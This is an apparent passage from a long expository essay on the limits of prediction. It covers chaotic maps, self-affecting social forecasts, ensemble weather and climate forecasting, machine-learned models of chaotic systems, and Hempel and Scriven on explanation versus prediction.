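Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of only one elementary rule that had been proved irreducible, rule 110. Its one easily predictable coarse version records only whether a block of cells is 01010. Rule 110 never produces that sequence, so after the start the forecast is always "no", which is correct but hardly useful. Rule 146 is a better example of the value of coarse descriptions, but nobody has proved that it is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld's results establish that when a system is irreducible at the level of single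 cells, its larger features may or may not be predictable, so each system has to be checked.

### When people hear the forecast

The program that proves Turing's forecaster wrong first gets the forecast of its own behavior, then does the opposite. Unlike the ant and the particle, people often receive forecasts of what they will do.

Suppose a radio station forecasts the fraction of a town's drivers who will use a bridge. The prospect of a traffic jam puts people off, so when the station announces a fraction p, the fraction who use the bridge is 0.8 − 0.5p. If the station announces 0.8, only 0.4 of the drivers come. If it announces 0.4, then 0.6 come. The forecast is correct only if p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53.

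The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that, under fairly general conditions, there is a forecast that comes true even though announcing it affects the outcome. Herbert Simon showed the same for election polls. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) gives the conditions as bounded quantities and an outcome that varies continuously with the forecast. If the forecast is a single fraction p, the outcome cannot be below it at p = 0 or above it at p = 1, so an outcome that changes without jumps must equal the forecast at some value of p. For several quantities, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

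A single contrarian breaks the continuity condition. Suppose one driver takes the bridge whenever the station forecasts a chance below one half that he will, and stays at home otherwise. The outcome drops from 1 to 0 when the forecast reaches one half, and never equals the forecast. A large crowd of contrarians is easier to forecast if they switch at different forecasts, because the number taking the bridge then falls gradually as the forecast rises.

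A correct forecast can exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know how people will react, including how far they will believe the announcement. In the bridge example, the station could find the answer by announcing each day the fraction that came the day before. Its announcements would go from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55, getting closer to 0.53 each time. If drivers reacted more than one for one, the same procedure would overshoot by more each day, although a correct forecast would still exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved economies a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

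When people copy one another, more than one forecast can be correct. If depositors withdraw their money whenever they expect others to, a trusted forecast of either a bank run or calm will come true, so the forecaster chooses the outcome rather than discovering it. Palacio-Vera shows that in such cases a correct public forecast can be possible even when a correct private one is not.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, from 2025, proves that accurate forecasts of social events are always possible, however the forecasts affect the outcome. It uses a statistical standard of accuracy, under which a set of tests cannot distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the forecast probabilities. Such a standard can be much weaker than predicting each outcome correctly, so the result does not contradict the example of the lone contrarian. If the station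 gives the contrarian a 49 per cent chance of coming on half the days and 51 per cent on the rest, the driver comes only on the 49 per cent days. The forecasts then match how often the driver comes overall, even though they are wrong every day about whether the driver is more likely to come or stay away.

### Forecasting oneself

A forecaster can get around the contrarian by keeping the forecast private, unless the forecaster is part of what has to be forecast.

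In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that even a calculating machine in a deterministic world could not completely predict its own future. It would need a full description of its present state, including the part of its memory that holds the description, and writing the description changes the state. A program can still contain a complete copy of its own text, and Turing's proof depends on this. But a machine cannot in general keep a running record of everything in its memory, because the record would fill the memory and leave no room to calculate. Popper later argued that nobody can forecast the content of a future scientific discovery without making the discovery now, so nobody can forecast the parts of history that depend on it.

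The physicist David Wolpert proved in 2001 that no computer can be guaranteed to predict every system outside itself correctly, if those systems can include other computers. Suppose computer A must predict computer B's answer, while B must give the opposite of A's answer. If A answers "yes", it is right only if B also answers "yes", but B is right only if it answers "no", so they cannot both be right. The proof doesn't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics, and it applies even to infinitely fast computers. It would also apply to Laplace's intellect, unless that intellect were outside the world it forecasts.

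These arguments rule out a forecaster that is guaranteed to be right about everything, including itself, but a forecaster can still be right about a great deal. A chess program can forecast that it will move within ten seconds, and it will be right if it has a timer that makes it move. People forecast themselves in much the same way. Someone who says they will be at the station at six is usually right, without calculating the state of their own brain, because they look at the clock and leave in time.

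## What can be forecast when the exact path cannot

Some things about a chaotic system can be forecast long after its exact path has become unpredictable, just as people can promise to be at the station at six without knowing which side of the street they will walk on. For example, if x is measured to within a millionth, the measurement is no longer any use for predicting x after forty steps of the map x → 4x(1 − x). But we can still predict that x has about a 20.5 per cent chance of being above 0.9.

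### The long-run distribution

That figure comes from the map's *invariant distribution*, a spread of values that stays the same after one step of the rule. Suppose a million copies of the map start from values that follow this distribution. Nearly every copy's value changes at each step, but the share of copies in each part of the range stays almost exactly the same.

Rudnicki (2024), in *Ergodic and chaotic properties of some biological models*, finds the distribution by relabelling the values. If x is written as sin²(πy/2), with y between 0 and 1, the map becomes the rule that Lorenz drew from the peaks in his three-equation model. That rule takes y to 2y when y is below a half and to 2(1 − y) otherwise. Each new value of y can come from two old ones, y/2 and 1 − y/2, and the new density at y is the average of the old densities at those two points. Copies that start evenly spread in y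 therefore stay evenly spread. If they start bunched up, the rule stretches every bump to twice its width, so the steepest slope falls by at least half with each step and the distribution soon flattens out.

In the long run, then, y is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Since x is above 0.9 whenever y is above about 0.795, this happens 20.5 per cent of the time. In terms of x, the density is

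1/(π√(x(1 − x))),

which is highest near 0 and 1. The top tenth of the range gets 20.5 per cent of the values and the middle tenth only 6.4 per cent. The first figure is easy to check: x will be above 0.9 at the next step only if it is now between about 0.342 and 0.658, and the formula gives the chance of that as 20.5 per cent too.

*Invariant density statistical quantifiers and a temperature for the logistic map* (2025) notes that the long-run density doesn't depend on the starting point. There are exceptions (if x starts at exactly 0.75, it stays there forever), but a starting point picked at random has zero probability of being one.

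Maps of this kind often describe animal populations, whose growth rates vary from year to year. In *Noisy fixed points*, Ayers and Radunskaya (2024) replaced the fixed growth rate of 4 with a number drawn at random between 3.87 and 4 at every step. They proved that the map still has a single long-run distribution and that every starting distribution converges to it. The ecologist Robert May, whose review made these maps famous, had argued that their statistics matter more in practice than their fine detail.

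### Quantities that chaos leaves alone

A measurement of x in the map eventually becomes useless, but in many physical systems part of what a measurement reveals stays useful. When balls collide on a frictionless billiard table, they pass energy to one another, but the total stays the same. Someone who knows the total energy to within 1 per cent at the start still knows it that precisely after a million collisions, even though they no longer have any idea where each ball is.

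In a sealed, insulated box of air, each molecule collides several billion times a second, so its path becomes unpredictable almost at once. But the number of molecules, the volume of the box and the total energy don't change, and once the gas has settled, they determine its temperature and pressure. Temperature and pressure are coarse variables, averages over so many molecules that the random variations nearly cancel, as they do in a large radioactive sample. We can therefore predict that heating the box from 20 °C to 50 °C will raise the pressure by about 10 per cent, without tracking individual molecules.

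John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that chaos helps explain why such short descriptions work. He treats an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that is relevant "far away" in time or space. Measuring a billiard ball gives the first few digits of its position. As the balls collide, their paths come to depend on digits too small to measure, so the measured digits become less and less useful for predicting later positions. The original information still exists, because the laws are reversible, but it is now about combinations of digits that nobody can observe. It is like knowing that two hidden coins match without knowing whether either one shows heads. The energy doesn't get mixed up with the unknown digits in this way, so knowing it still helps with prediction much later.

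The argument also applies to distance in space. When two people talk, the air between them scrambles the motions of individual molecules, and only the larger vibrations of the sound carry information from one to the other.

This explains why conserved quantities make good summaries, but it doesn't show that a system has only a few of them. A summary of a gas would be useless if it needed almost as many numbers as there are molecules, and Wentworth accepts that only observation can settle how short the summaries are. Some small details also survive for other reasons. For example, cells copy genes so accurately that a change in one molecule of DNA can matter many generations later. Chaos alone is not enough to support Wentworth's broader hypothesis that very different kinds of minds would arrive at roughly the same concepts.

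### Ensembles

When a forecaster can no longer name one outcome, but more than the long-run distribution is still predictable, an ensemble can show how much. ECMWF's *High resolution mean sea level pressure and ensemble spread* describes the European centre's ensemble as 51 runs of one model with slightly different starting conditions and physical settings. Forecasters turn the runs into probabilities by counting. In an example from the British Met Office's guide *Understanding ensemble forecasting*, six of 24 runs produce more than 5 mm of rain, so the chance of that much rain is 25 per cent. Forecasters can have more confidence in the forecast if the runs stay close together than if they separate quickly.

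Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, recalls that some colleagues saw no need for ensemble forecasts. Because ten-day forecasts fell within the two-week limit of predictability, they wanted to use the computing power to make a single forecast as good as possible. Palmer answered that the limit is only an average, and that even an excellent model will sometimes fail badly within a few days.

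The standard example is the storm that hit southern England on the night of 15 October 1987. The BBC forecaster Michael Fish, who had only a single forecast to go on, had told viewers not to worry about a hurricane. *Uncertainty in weather and climate prediction* (Slingo and Palmer, 2011) shows a retrospective ensemble forecast for that night, started from conditions 66 hours earlier. The single best forecast missed the storm, but a substantial fraction of the 50 other runs produced a deep low-pressure system. Meteorologists chose this case because it was a famous failure, so it shows that an ensemble can indicate a storm that a single forecast misses, but not how often this happens.

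The better test is whether, over many forecasts, events given a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten. Forecasters call an ensemble that passes this test *reliable*. *Flow-dependent reliability* (Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues, 2017) describes the real weather in a reliable system as behaving like one more member of the ensemble. With 51 runs, it should fall outside the ensemble's range in about two forecasts out of 52. The runs in early ensembles stayed too close together, so the forecasts were overconfident. ECMWF fixed most of this by choosing starting disturbances that grow quickly and adding random variations to the model's calculations.

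A useful ensemble must be reliable and also give probabilities that differ from the long-run averages, because a forecaster who always quotes those averages is reliable too. As the demon's apprentice found, good measurements don't make probabilities trustworthy if the rule is wrong.

Rare events are especially difficult to forecast. If an event has a 2 per cent chance of happening, the chance that none of 51 runs will contain it is better than one in three. If the event has a one-in-a-thousand chance, an ensemble of that size will miss it about 95 per cent of the time. Averaging the runs makes this worse because, as Palmer points out, it filters out the extreme events that people most need to hear about. Larger ensembles help, and learned models can produce them quickly. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, a forecast takes less than a minute on one graphics processor.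 But more runs don't help if the model can't produce the event, and it takes a very long record to check whether a one-in-a-thousand probability was right.

### Why the climate is easier to forecast than next month's rain

In his 1975 paper, Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. A prediction of the *first kind* starts from present conditions and follows how the statistics of the weather change over time, for instance whether next winter will be colder than normal. A prediction of the *second kind* describes how those statistics would differ if outside conditions changed. Lorenz's example was a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. This kind of prediction does not give the order in which the weather will occur.

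In January, people can predict that July will be warmer in Lisbon, even though they can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day in July. This forecast doesn't require measuring today's weather, because it depends on how much sunlight Lisbon gets in summer.

Lorenz's three-equation model is a simple example of this. Its trajectory circles one of two centres for a while, then switches to the other at irregular intervals. Slingo and Palmer explain that adding a constant push to the equations leaves these two patterns, or *regimes*, unchanged but makes the trajectory spend more time in one of them. Even a weak push changes the proportions predictably, although the times of the switches remain unpredictable. *Environmental prediction, risk assessment and extreme events* compares seasonal forecasting to roulette, with red slots for a flood and black slots for no flood. Information about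 the coming season changes the proportion of red slots but does not reveal where the ball will land.

Global warming depends mostly on outside conditions. Extra carbon dioxide reduces the heat that escapes to space, so the Earth gains heat until it is warm enough to give off as much as it absorbs. Winds and ocean currents move this heat around chaotically but can't destroy it, just as collisions between billiard balls can't change their total energy.

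The trend is also easier to see over a long period than a short one. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) estimates that human-induced warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025 and is currently increasing by 0.27 °C per decade. At that rate, the increase is about 0.002 °C in a month, far too little to show up in the weather, but about 0.8 °C in thirty years.

Past climate projections have done well. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, compared projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. NASA reports that ten of the 17 projections closely matched the observations. The number rose to 14 after accounting for differences between the carbon dioxide and other influences the modellers had assumed and those that occurred. None of the models started from the observed state of the atmosphere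 and oceans, so their success can't have come from accurate starting conditions.

The adjustment from ten to 14 matters because a prediction of the second kind is conditional on the course that carbon dioxide follows, and forecasting that course means forecasting what people will do. In 1988, James Hansen and colleagues projected warming of 0.35, 0.29 or 0.15 °C per decade under three scenarios. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, a page that climate scientists update every year, gives the observed rate since 1984 as 0.23 °C per decade, about a fifth below the middle projection. The comparison alone can't show how much of the gap comes from the scenario and how much from the model.

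Structural model error also remains when a forecast doesn't need an exact starting state. Slingo and Palmer say that beyond a decade or so, the starting state of the oceans has little influence, and that the main uncertainty apart from future emissions is how the models are built. Some of the models in use from about 2019 to 2025 simulate faster warming than is consistent with the evidence, so RealClimate also shows results for only the models whose response to carbon dioxide is in a range that experts consider likely. These models fit the observations well, but the range was partly based on observations, so the fit is not an independent test. Rainfall is harder to forecast than temperature. Palmer reports that many forecasts of average seasonal rainfall are far from reliable, and takes this as a reason to be cautious about regional rainfall projections under climate change.

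Lorenz also noticed that the two kinds of prediction can interfere with each other. If slow changes in the ocean make the next century predictable from present conditions, that century is not typical of the long run. A simulation of a single century would then be a poor guide to how extra carbon dioxide changes the long-run statistics, and the modeller would have to run it for much longer.

### Several climates, thresholds and drift

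A system can have more than one set of long-run statistics. Lorenz called a system *transitive* if it has one set and *intransitive* if it has two or more, in which case the starting state can determine which set lasts forever. Both types occur in laboratory experiments with rotating pans of unevenly heated water. *Almost intransitive* systems, which fall between the two, keep one set of statistics for a long time and then change to another without any obvious outside cause.

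It is not obvious whether the Earth's climate is transitive or intransitive. Some of the simplest climate models have two steady states, one like the present and one like an ice age. A cold, icy Earth can stay cold because ice reflects sunlight. But Lorenz warned that changing one poorly known constant in such a model is often enough to make a transitive system intransitive, so simple models can't show which type the climate is. In 1975, computers were too slow to run the detailed models for long enough to find out.

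Changing the outside conditions can also change which long-run behaviour is possible. A *tipping point* is a threshold at which a small change in conditions produces a large change in long-run behaviour. If the 4 in the map becomes 3.83, almost every sequence settles into a repeating cycle of about 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. x is then above 0.9 at every third step, instead of having a 20.5 per cent chance of being above it. The threshold for this cycle is 1 + √8, or about 3.8284.

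Just below the threshold, at 3.8282, x nearly repeats the three values for long stretches, breaks into irregular motion and then returns to the near-cycle. Someone who watched only one of the calm stretches would get the long-run statistics badly wrong. *Exact invariant measures* (2015) warns that a trajectory can go through a long calm or temporary phase before it becomes fully chaotic. Slingo and Palmer raise a similar possibility for the climate, where a weak push changes how often each regime occurs but a strong one may create new regimes. They leave open whether greenhouse gases push hard enough to do this. If greenhouse gases do create new regimes, records of past weather would contain no examples of them.

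Even without a threshold, a steady drift makes old statistics misleading. Slingo and Palmer describe the British seasonal forecast for the winter of 2009–10. When forecasters calibrated it against the previous 40 years, it gave a 20 per cent chance of a cold winter. Calibrating it against only the previous ten years would have raised the chance to over 40 per cent. The longer record contains more winters, but it includes more from an older, cooler climate. The shorter record is more up to date, but with only ten winters, a single unusual year can change the result considerably.

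## Forecasting with rules learned from data

Apart from the learned weather models, every forecast discussed so far has started from a rule that someone wrote down. An ecologist with thirty years of population counts often has no such rule and must infer one from the record. The inferred rule will be slightly wrong, so the ecologist faces the same problems that structural model error caused the demon's apprentice. Inferring the rule also adds a new problem, because the record covers only the states that the system has been in.

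### Recovering an equation

One approach is to look for an explicit equation that fits the data. The best-known method is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced in 2016. The user lists terms that might appear in the equation, such as x, x² and x³. SINDy finds the coefficients that best fit the data, deletes the terms with small coefficients, and fits the rest again. It assumes that the true equation has only a few terms.

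Suppose someone records the map x → 4x(1 − x) to two decimal places, without knowing the rule, and gets 0.30, 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02, 0.09 and 0.32. This gives six pairs of a value and its successor. With a constant, x, x² and x³ as the candidate terms, the best fit for the next value is

0.01 + 3.85x − 3.60x² − 0.28x³.

Deleting every term with a multiple below 0.5 and fitting again gives 4.01x − 4.02x², very close to the true rule, 4x − 4x². The two never differ by more than 0.01 in a single step. Starting from the last observation, 0.32, the recovered rule stays within 0.1 of the true sequence for nine steps. (For a system that changes continuously, the method fits rates of change, which the user has to estimate from the record.)

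SINDy fails if the true equation can't be written as a short sum of terms from its list of candidate terms. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (Zhai, Grebogi and Lai, 2026) gives the example of the Ikeda map, which describes a pulse of light in an optical cavity. The map has only two variables, but its rule contains an exponential with a fraction in the exponent, which no short sum of powers or sines and cosines can reproduce.

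### Training a network to take the next step

The other approach trains a neural network to predict the next state from the present one, without producing a readable equation. Like GraphCast, the network forecasts further ahead by using its own outputs as inputs.

*Reservoir computing* is an early way to do this that takes little computation. The reservoir is a network of several hundred units with random connections that never change. At each step, every unit combines the latest observation with the previous values of the units connected to it, so the reservoir retains information about recent observations that fades over time. Training adjusts only the last layer, which predicts the next observation as a weighted sum of the units' values. This is ordinary linear regression, and it is fast. Zhai and colleagues trained reservoirs for three chaotic systems in less than two seconds each.

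In 2017, Jaideep Pathak and colleagues used reservoirs to reproduce the long-run behaviour of chaotic systems. In 2018, they used them to forecast large systems that are chaotic in both space and time, without using the systems' equations. *Panda* (Lai, Bao and Gilpin, 2025) lists the 2018 work among studies that forecast chaos well beyond the usual timescale. This is consistent with the horizon formula, since a sufficiently accurate rule can stay close to the true system for many Lyapunov times.

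### Close forecasts and realistic ones

Researchers test a learned rule by counting how many Lyapunov times its forecast stays close to the real trajectory. They also run it for much longer to see whether it reproduces the system's long-run statistics, such as how often the trajectory visits each region and how fast nearby trajectories separate.

A model can do well on forecast error and badly on reproducing a system's fluctuations, or the reverse. Beyond the forecast horizon of the map x → 4x(1 − x), always forecasting the average, 0.5, gives a mean squared error of 1/8. A model that has the same pattern of fluctuations as the map but is uncorrelated with it has an error of 1/4. Training a network to minimise squared error at long lead times therefore favours a constant forecast over a realistic fluctuation.

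High accuracy over a single step guarantees neither kind of success. The recovered rule 4.01x − 4.02x² is right to within 0.01 at each step, but its forecast from 0.32 fails at the tenth step. It does much worse in the long run, because once x rises above about 0.9975, which takes about thirty steps on average, the next value is negative and the numbers then more than quadruple in size at every step.

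*When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy, 2024) reports a less obvious failure. A network trained on 10,000 points from Lorenz's three-equation model had an average error below 5 per cent on 8,000 test points. But when run for a long time, it traced a path unlike almost every true trajectory. Park and colleagues then trained networks to match both the values of the true rule and its slopes, meaning how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. The table gives the distance between each network's long-run distribution and the true one, measured as the average distance one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other.

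| Type of network | Trained on values only | Trained on values and slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain (multilayer perceptron) | 19.0 | 0.68 |
| With shortcut connections (ResNet) | 1.36 | 0.14 |
| Using waves (Fourier neural operator) | 10.5 | 1.31 |

Slopes determine how errors grow, and a curve with fine ripples can stay very close to a smooth curve but have completely different slopes. The network trained only on values got the growth of errors about right, but not their much faster shrinking in another direction, which draws trajectories back together. Training on slopes as well remedies this, but a plain record of observations contains only the rule's values.

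### Keeping a learned model within bounds

Neural networks can produce values that grow without limit, just as the recovered equation does. Tang, Sapsis and Azizan (2024), in *Learning Chaotic Dynamics with Embedded Dissipativity*, describe this happening in a 50,000-step run of a network trained on a five-variable version of the system Lorenz devised in 1996. They published their method for preventing it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, and Chandler (2026) reported it for MIT News that November in *New approach enables physically consistent AI models of chaotic systems*.

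The method is for *dissipative* systems, which always end up in a bounded region wherever they start. Besides the network that gives the velocity at each state, it learns an energy-like quantity V, shaped like a bowl, and a level c. The states with V below c fill an ellipsoid. A final layer then enforces the condition

dV/dt ≤ c − V.

Outside the ellipsoid the right-hand side is negative, so V falls, and the excess V − c shrinks by a factor of at least 2.7 in each unit of time. V cannot rise on the surface, so a trajectory inside the ellipsoid stays inside.

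When the network's velocity breaks the condition, the layer makes the smallest change that restores it. Suppose V = x² + y², c = 16, and the state is (3, 4). V is 25, so it has to fall at a rate of at least 25 − 16 = 9. If the network gives the velocity (1, 1), V rises at a rate of 14 instead. V increases fastest along its gradient, which is (6, 8) at this state. The layer subtracts 0.23 times the gradient from the velocity to get (−0.38, −0.84), which makes V fall at a rate of exactly 9.

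The condition alone would allow an enormous ellipsoid, so training also penalises its volume. With the extra layer, the network's forecasts for Lorenz's system stayed bounded for all 50,000 steps and closely matched the true system's mix of fast and slow fluctuations. *ECO* (Goertzen, Tang and Azizan, 2026) extended the guarantee to equations for quantities that vary over space, including the Navier–Stokes equations.

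"Chaos does not mean anything can happen," Azizan told Chandler. But a bounded forecast can still be badly wrong. For example, the crudest way to keep the recovered rule 4.01x − 4.02x² in range is to replace any negative value with 0, which makes every later value 0 as well. The MIT method is much less crude, but it guarantees only that the trajectory stays bounded. The evidence that its statistics are accurate is experimental. The method also doesn't suit systems that lose no energy, such as planets moving under gravity alone.

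### Models pretrained on many systems

Each of these models learns one system from that system's data. A *pretrained* model learns from many systems in advance, then forecasts a new one from a short stretch of observations without further training.

To train such a model, called Panda, Lai and colleagues needed many more chaotic systems than anyone had published. They started with 129 known ones, changed their constants at random, and joined them in pairs so that one system drove the other. They kept only the combinations that passed a series of tests for chaos, about 20,000 in all. Panda has 21 million adjustable numbers. It forecast 9,300 systems that were not in its training data more accurately than several general-purpose time-series models did, including one almost ten times its size.

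The held-out systems came from the same breeding procedure as the training systems, so the two sets are similar in kind. Real measurements are a harder test, and Panda also did better on these than Chronos, a general time-series model that Lai and colleagues had retrained on their chaotic systems. The measurements came from a double pendulum, a crawling worm and a network of electronic circuits. In another experiment, Lai and colleagues kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied the number of systems it covered, from about 156 systems with 128 trajectories each to 20,000 systems with one trajectory each. Forecasts of unseen systems improved steadily as the number of training systems rose.

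Panda's training rewards short-term accuracy, and its long forecasts eventually approach the average, as would be expected from the comparison of squared errors. Over 512 steps, Panda's distribution of states was closer to the true distribution than the retrained Chronos's was, but over 3,072 steps it was slightly further away.

Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, designed the DynaMix model to forecast long-term behavior. It has only about 10,000 parameters and was trained on 34 systems. It mixes the outputs of several small networks in proportions that depend on its current state and the observations supplied. During training, it ran on its own outputs for a while before the procedure reset it to the data. It therefore had to learn how its forecasts affected later ones, while the resets kept errors from growing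 uncontrollably.

Hemmer and Durstewitz ran DynaMix for 10,000 steps on 54 systems that it had not trained on. It reproduced their long-run statistics better than all the other pretrained models in the comparison, including Panda, and its ten-step forecasts were about as good as the best of theirs. In Lorenz's three-equation model, nearby trajectories separate at a rate, called the Lyapunov exponent, of about 0.87. The rate was 0.96 for DynaMix and 0.02 for Chronos. Chronos's rate was so low because it kept repeating a piece of the record.

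### Copying the past

In *Context parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) turned this repetition into a forecasting method. The method finds the earlier stretch of the record most similar to the last few observations and copies what came next. In the two-decimal record of the map, the last value is 0.32 and the closest earlier one is 0.30, so the forecast is 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02, 0.09 and so on. Copying needs no rule and stays within 0.1 of the true sequence for five steps, compared with nine for the recovered equation.

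Zhang and Gilpin tested copying on 135 chaotic systems, with forecasts ten Lyapunov times long. Given 512 observations, copying was more accurate than DynaMix and five general time-series models, including Chronos, and its forecasts also matched the true distribution of states more closely. They did not test Panda.

Copying works because bounded trajectories keep returning close to earlier states, as Lorenz argued in 1963. Among N recorded states, the nearest to the current one is typically at a distance proportional to N^(−1/d), where d is the dimension of the set of states the system visits. With this distance as the starting error in the horizon formula, a record ten times as long extends the forecast by 2.3/d Lyapunov times. For Lorenz's three equations, d is about 2, so the gain is a little over one Lyapunov time. If d were 100, the gain would be about a fortieth of a Lyapunov time.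 Copying therefore suits the systems in Zhang and Gilpin's main test, which have between three and six variables, but it would not work for the day-to-day weather of the whole globe.

Zhang and Gilpin's results seem to contradict Hemmer and Durstewitz's, but the two tests differ in length. Zhang and Gilpin's forecasts covered 300 points, and over that span a replayed piece of a real trajectory looks realistic. Over 10,000 steps, the copy repeats in a loop, which a chaotic system never does.

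In July 2026, Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, connected the two kinds of behaviour. They simplified DynaMix step by step until almost nothing was left, and called the result DynaBase. If z is the current state, c the nearest recorded state and c′ the state that followed c, then in its simplest form

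next state = c′ + α(z − c).

With α = 0, the forecast just copies the record. With α = 1, it runs parallel to the recorded trajectory at a constant distance. With α above 1, the gap widens at every step until a different recorded state is nearest, so the forecast can be chaotic while staying close to the record.

The best value of α depends on the purpose. When Hemmer and colleagues chose it to minimise the error one step ahead, it was usually below 1, on the side of copying. When they chose it to match long-run statistics, the median was about 1.01. Across the test systems, the Lyapunov exponents of the models tuned for long-run statistics correlated at 0.90 with the true ones, compared with 0.18 for the models tuned for one-step error. Even with α fixed at 1.006 for every system, DynaBase did about as well as networks trained separately on each system.

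A model built from a record and a single number can therefore reproduce much of a system's long-run behaviour without containing anything that resembles the system's equations. However, DynaBase distorts the details. Near each recorded state, it stretches errors equally in every direction, whereas a real dissipative system stretches them in some directions and shrinks them in others. It also represents states far from the record poorly. Hemmer and colleagues present it mainly as a research tool.

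Copying may matter for larger models too. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (Lim, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies flow matching, a popular way of training networks to generate forecasts. It proves that, for a finite record, the mathematically best solution is a weighted average of recorded steps plus a correction. Trained networks only approximate this solution, so the proof doesn't show how much they copy.

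### Regimes missing from the record

A model that copies cannot forecast behaviour that has never occurred in its record. Zhai and colleagues tested whether other learned models can, using a simulated food chain of a resource, a consumer and a predator. A number K sets how much of the resource the environment can support. Below K = 0.99976 the populations fluctuate chaotically forever. Above it they fluctuate for a while and then collapse. (The map x → 4x(1 − x) has a threshold of the same kind, and the recovered rule ran away because it had replaced 4 with 4.01.)

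Zhai and colleagues trained reservoirs and *transformers*, the type of network behind large language models, on records from K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, with K as an extra input. Both forecast well at those values. The researchers then raised K past the threshold in small steps to see when each model would predict a collapse. The reservoirs predicted one in all 1,000 runs, at an average K of 0.99986, while the transformers did so in 38 per cent of runs, at an average K of 1.15. In a model of an electrical grid, the transformers predicted a collapse in about one run in a thousand, and in the Ikeda map in none. Training them on 27 values of K instead of three did not noticeably help.

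The comparison somewhat favours the reservoirs, because Zhai and colleagues tuned the reservoirs for each system but used the same transformer settings for all three. They did try three other transformer sizes, but these performed no better. Their explanation, which they call heuristic, is that a reservoir is itself a dynamical system whose behaviour shifts smoothly as K changes, while a transformer learns to continue the patterns in its training data.

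Zhai and colleagues also tried Panda and the newer Chronos-2 on the food chain, without retraining. Panda's population forecasts were accurate for several cycles and then became inaccurate, while Chronos-2 was less accurate from the start. Neither gave reliable warning of the collapse. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment, since they show only example runs and give no success rates.

Niclas Göring and colleagues had argued in 2024 that a learner cannot in general infer regimes that are absent from its data. If two food chains behaved identically up to K = 0.99, but one collapsed at 1.0 and the other at 1.1, no method could tell them apart using only records up to 0.99. The reservoirs' success doesn't contradict this. A learner's predictions beyond its data depend on its *inductive bias*, the kind of pattern it favours when several fit the data, and the reservoirs' bias happened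 to suit these systems. SINDy's users also introduce a bias when they choose which terms go on the list. If the list is right, the recovered equation can hold for values of K that nobody has observed, but nobody can confirm from the record alone that the list is right.

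## Explaining without predicting, and predicting without explaining

Someone who forecasts a chaotic system by copying an earlier stretch of its record may do well for a while without understanding why the system behaves as it does, so explanation seems to differ from forecasting. But the leading mid-twentieth-century philosophical theory of explanation held that a good explanation and a good prediction are the same argument, used at different times.

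### The symmetry thesis

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim begin with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops slightly, because the glass warms first and expands, leaving more room inside. When the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands much more than the glass did and rises fast. The explanation combines facts about the case (a glass tube, hot water) with general laws about how glass and mercury expand, and together these imply that the mercury will drop and then rise.

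Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation:

1. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises.
2. The premises must include general laws, and the deduction must need them.
3. Observation or experiment must be able to test the premises, at least in principle.
4. The premises must be true.

They then claimed that the same analysis applies to predictions. The argument is an explanation if someone finds the premises after the event, and a prediction if someone deduces the event from them before it happens. So an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. This became known as the *symmetry thesis*.

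Halley's comet fits it well. The calculation that predicted its return in 1986 now explains why it came when it did. (Hempel and Oppenheim left statistical laws, which only make an event more or less likely, for another occasion.)

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel (1965) later divided the thesis into two claims. He continued to defend the claim that every adequate explanation could have been a prediction, but left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

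### Explaining what nobody could have predicted

The philosopher Michael Scriven argued against the symmetry thesis with the example of paresis, a brain disease that affects only people with untreated syphilis, and only a few of them. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by the earlier syphilis. But a doctor who had known only about the syphilis should have predicted that the patient would not develop paresis, since most such patients don't.

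Hempel replied that syphilis alone can't be an adequate explanation, because paresis rarely follows it. Otherwise we could explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes by saying that he bought a ticket.

This is only half right. Syphilis explains why this patient has paresis when a neighbour who never had syphilis does not, but not why this patient has it when most other people with syphilis do not. Similarly, the ticket explains why the man won and his brother, who had no ticket, did not. What counts as an explanation here depends on the comparison the questioner has in mind, which Hempel's conditions leave out.

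Another of Scriven's examples is a collapsed bridge. Suppose engineers know that only an excessive load, outside damage or metal fatigue could have brought it down, and they rule out the first two. They can conclude that the metal was fatigued badly enough to fail. But part of their evidence for this is the collapse itself, so they could not have used the same argument to predict the collapse.

Hempel called such explanations *self-evidencing* and accepted that they can be good. They aren't circular, because nobody is using the collapse to prove that the bridge collapsed. He also thought they were consistent with his claim, because it is conditional. If the engineers had known beforehand how weak the metal was, they could have predicted the collapse. In their month-long GraphCast runs, Vonich and Hakim similarly used the later weather to find the starting states that account for it.

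Hempel's defence works, but it leaves the claim with little content. He admitted that for explanations of this deductive kind the claim is "an almost trivial truth", since premises that logically imply an event would also have implied it the day before. The claim is about arguments, so it does not guarantee that any forecaster could have known the premises in time, and no forecaster could for a chaotic system far enough ahead.

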